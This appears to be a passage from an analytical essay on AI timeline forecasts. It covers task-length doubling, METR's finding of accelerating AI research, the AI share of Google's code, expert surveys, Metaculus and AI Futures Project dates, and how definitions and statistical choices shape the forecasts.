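The doubling time doesn't have to stay constant either. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38 months. The Redwood Research post predicts that doublings will get faster past some point, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time, the task length would reach infinity after 40 months, but long before that an AI would run into tasks limited by something else, such as slow experiments.

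By late 2026 there was evidence on both sides. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR saw some probability that most of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's team had not expected this. Outsiders could easily miss the acceleration because it is much clearer in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. They also can't fully check the finding, because the published report leaves out Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks.

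Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, because computer-marked tests favour clear-cut tasks and real work is messier. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He says the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

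Both findings could be right, because METR's investigation measured progress largely with Epoch's index of benchmark scores, while Naam looked at work inside companies. AI could improve faster on benchmarks while its use in messy projects lags further behind. In that case, the dates in the table would be reasonable for tasks like METR's but too early for most jobs.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the summer of 2025. They project success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, if recent trends continue.

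The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If the odds of success grow at a constant rate, the 60% and 70% figures lead to about 92% at the start of 2030, within the projected range, but the curve doesn't reach 99% until about 2036. A straight line through the same two figures would reach 100% in 2029 and then keep rising, which is impossible. "Success" means work of minimally sufficient quality, which might satisfy an employer who needs a routine summary but would not show that AI had passed skilled professionals.

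Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives a reason to expect all such projections to come out too early. People discover the full difficulty of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers had to teach driverless cars to stay in lane before they could find out how the cars would cope with fire hoses, wet concrete (which one car drove into), or people who put traffic cones on their bonnets to confuse them. Solving each problem exposed others, which pushed completion further away.

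That is a good warning about jobs that nobody has fully described. But Cotra's forecast erred in the other direction, and that post's writer, who then thought of AGI in terms of decades, also doubted that larger language models would lead to anything like it. Adding a few years to every forecast is therefore not a reliable way to be cautious.

### AI's share of Google's code

Forecasters can also treat AI as a technology replacing an older one. Google has said that AI produced 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, so by this measure AI overtook people in 2025.

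In Fisher and Pry's model, the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's grows at a constant rate. For Google's code, this ratio tripled from 1/3 to 1 in about twelve months, then from 1 to 3 in about six, so no single curve of this kind fits both steps. At the first rate, going from 10% to 90% takes four years, and AI would write 90% of Google's code by autumn 2027. At the second rate, it takes two years, and AI would reach 90% by autumn 2026.

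The date of equal shares is less sensitive. A line through only the first and last figures puts it in July 2025, about three months too early. Three round numbers from one company can therefore date the point of equal shares fairly well, but they are a poor guide to how fast the change will finish. They would be an even poorer guide if Google had changed what it counted as AI-written code.

The share of code an AI system writes also doesn't measure its ability. Suppose engineers write 100 lines a day, and an AI system then adds 300 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI's share is 75%, although it hasn't replaced any human work. Its lines might be routine tests, with every difficult decision still made in the engineers' code.

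People can remain essential even when AI writes almost all the code, as it did in the two large projects described in the Redwood Research post. The person who assigned the projects first spent an hour or two writing guidance for the AI agents. He still had to remind them what to prioritise and tell them to keep going when they treated the work as finished.

### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group published the newest edition in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The group asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, an ability it calls high-level machine intelligence.

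| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Differences in question wording can't explain much of this change, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the earlier editions. The date has moved 19 years closer in eight years, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier again next year already have a reason to move it now. The trend is therefore a weak reason to think the 2024 date was too late, weak because new evidence could also push the date back.

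Survey respondents also estimate when every occupation will become fully automatable. In the newest edition, the date by which this had a 50% chance of happening was 2098, 56 years after the equivalent date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see which occupation people could not hand over to them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the time it takes to put AI to work in the economy. But the question is whether occupations could be automated, not whether employers have automated them. AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio. Some respondents may think of a list of separate tasks for one question and of a nurse or a judge for the other. The gap was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

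The published date also depends on statistical choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves. If a researcher gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within forty, no answer reaches 50%, so the even-odds date depends on how the curve continues. A straight line reaches 50% after 50 years, while a curve that flattens reaches it later or never.

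The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. These researchers may know more than others about unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

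The same label can refer to different standards. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012–13 that gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, close to the newest AI Impacts date. The survey defined this as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a far lower standard than the AI Impacts definition, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Experts' expectations have therefore changed a lot, even though the two dates are similar.

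### Forecasts and their definitions

Other groups have asked people who forecast regularly or built their own models. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has one question about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the first general AI system. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes detailed scenarios and updates them.

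| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
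| Its superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | AI can program with full autonomy | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2034 |

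Definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. The institute's panel considered an easier standard than AI Impacts did, one that left out physical jobs, and answered more than a year later, after AI had improved a great deal. Even so, the panel predicted later dates. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from who answered and how the institute asked the question.

The institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, put the date at 2050. Someone who held both views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their even-odds date without the condition would be later.

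The panel's answers can also be predictions of what the panel itself will conclude, rather than probabilities of an event. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of one result after criticism. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will consider a "rapid" scenario the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, none of them would expect it to win a majority.

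AI Futures' first forecast shows how a headline year can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes a forecast in which an intelligence explosion passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The forecasters called 2027 the most likely year. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen that year.

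By January 2026 the group had moved its forecast for autonomous programming to the early 2030s, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his team's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out. An author at the AI Futures Project later explained that the team had overestimated one input, how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR's study showing that AI could slow them down had not yet come out. By late 2025 the help had reached about the level the team had assumed for the beginning of the year.

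By contrast, METR's later findings at Anthropic put the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, according to thezvi. A forecast can therefore look too early in January and too late in November even if the definition hasn't changed.

Cotra's recent forecasts vary the definition while the forecaster and the evidence stay the same. In Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy, when AI can just about continue the research alone, within about two years. She expected parity about two years after that, and supremacy, when people only get in AI's way, within another year. Her forecast therefore ranges from about two years to about five depending on the definition, which is consistent with her remark that definitions can double or triple a short forecast.

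She expects the physical industries that supply AI with chips and power to be automated later still. Mining, building and repairing machines without human help would take far more robots as well as better AI. So even if her dates for AI research are right, a singularity defined by AI passing people at physical work would come later than one defined by AI research.

In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, asking about human-level AI and self-improvement separately, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system helps create a better version that can continue with little human intervention.

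| | Already exists | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 22.3% | A further 24.3% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 26.2% | A further 21.4% |

The sample is so small that the difference in the first column is only four people. Nothing in the poll suggests that researchers expect a long gap between the two events, but they were judging a fairly modest form of self-improvement. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed.
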